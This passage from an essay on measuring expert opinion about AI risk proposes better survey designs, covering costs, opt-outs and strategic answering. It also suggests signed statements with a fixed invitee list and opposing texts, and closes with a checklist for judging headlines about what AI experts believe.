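In this example, the payments would cost at most $130,000, with $50 for each of the 600 early respondents and $500 for each of the 200 people in the follow-up. ESPAI spent about as much on payments in 2023, but spread the money over everyone it could find, while this design invites a tenth as many people and tries much harder to reach them. The other expert groups, testing and staff would add to the cost, and a careful survey of all five groups might cost several times as much as ESPAI. That would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of any policy the survey might inform.

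Part of the current dispute is about what researchers believe, and a more accurate survey can settle that part, even though the beliefs it records are still guesses.

Definitions, example futures and control questions all make a survey longer, and some people will drop out as it gets longer. Organisers can shorten it for each person by giving different questions to random parts of the sample, as ESPAI does. When surveying a small group, though, they would have to drop some of the experiments. There may be only a few hundred AI safety researchers to invite, and splitting 150 respondents four ways would leave fewer than 40 per version.

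Joint authorship could also be slow. Two hostile teams could spend a year arguing over the meaning of "main cause", and the field would have changed by then. A deadline would help, after which any wording still in dispute would go to the sample in two versions. Repeated invitations also annoy people, and surveyors must stop contacting anyone who asks them to. Vickers and colleagues let scientists opt out permanently in two clicks, and only 0.3% did. An AI survey should count people who opt out as refusals rather than quietly replace them with more willing respondents.

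The most serious objection is that a survey that affects policy may stop measuring honest opinion. Finke notes that companies would work to satisfy any condition for relaxing a treaty, whatever its original purpose. If the limits on AI ended when the median estimate of extinction risk fell below 1%, a researcher who put the risk at 3% would have a reason to answer zero if they wanted the limits lifted, or 50% if they wanted them kept. Companies might also encourage their staff to take part. Governments should therefore use the survey to decide what to investigate, and leave the final decision to people who can examine the arguments and be held accountable for the result.

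### A statement with a denominator

Signed statements could be much more informative if the organisers invited a fixed list of people and let nobody else sign. The list might include everyone who reviewed papers in a senior role at the three largest machine-learning conferences that year. The organisers would publish the selection rule and the number of people it covers before inviting anyone. Celebrities and heads of state could have a separate list.

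Each person would then sign, decline or not reply, and the organisers would publish all three totals. This would prevent a common misreading. Finke, for example, writes that a "plurality of leading figures" in AI signed the 2023 extinction statement, which may be true, but readers can't tell from a list that doesn't record refusals.

Critics should write a second text that contradicts the original, and the same people should receive both in random order. If the original says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the second could say that the risk is too speculative to be one. An ordinary list of signatures gives at best a minimum level of support, but two opposed lists also give a maximum. Suppose that 1,000 people receive both texts, 400 sign only the first, 250 sign only the second, and 350 sign neither. If people sign only what they believe, support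 for the first text is between 40% and 75%. The organisers should also report how many people sign both, since those people have either misread a text or don't see a conflict.

People should also be able to sign privately, with an independent body checking who they are and publishing only the total. If 150 of the 400 signatures on the first text were private, that would suggest that many people who agree with it feel some pressure not to say so publicly. If private signatures were more common on the second text, its supporters would seem to feel more of that pressure.

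With all these changes, a statement is almost a one-question survey whose respondents may choose to be named. Campaigners may see little reason to run one, since they want a list of impressive names, not a public record of everyone who declined. A refusal rate of 60% would be awkward for a petition even if most of those who refused were just busy. A national academy or scientific society would be a more likely host, because it already has a membership list and doesn't need a particular result. Campaigners who keep the traditional format could still easily publish how many people they invited, and readers would learn more from that number than from another thousand names.

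### Reading a headline about AI experts

Readers can check most claims about what AI experts believe by asking a few questions. The answers are usually in the original study, even when news stories omit them.

- Who could take part, and how did the organisers choose them?
- How many people did the organisers invite, and how many answered or signed?
- Was the event extinction, disempowerment or some other catastrophe?
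- By when, and on what assumptions? A 10% risk if nobody acts may be compatible with a 1% risk overall.
- Is the percentage a probability or a share of people?
- If it is an average, how far apart were the answers?
- What happened to the people who didn't know? Leaving them out turned 44% of a panel of economists into 96%.
- Did the organisers try another wording? If a small change moves the result a lot, the exact figure deserves little weight.
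- Who paid, who wrote the questions, and did they choose the headline figure before they saw the data?
- Has a different team found something similar with a different method? If not, treat the number as provisional.
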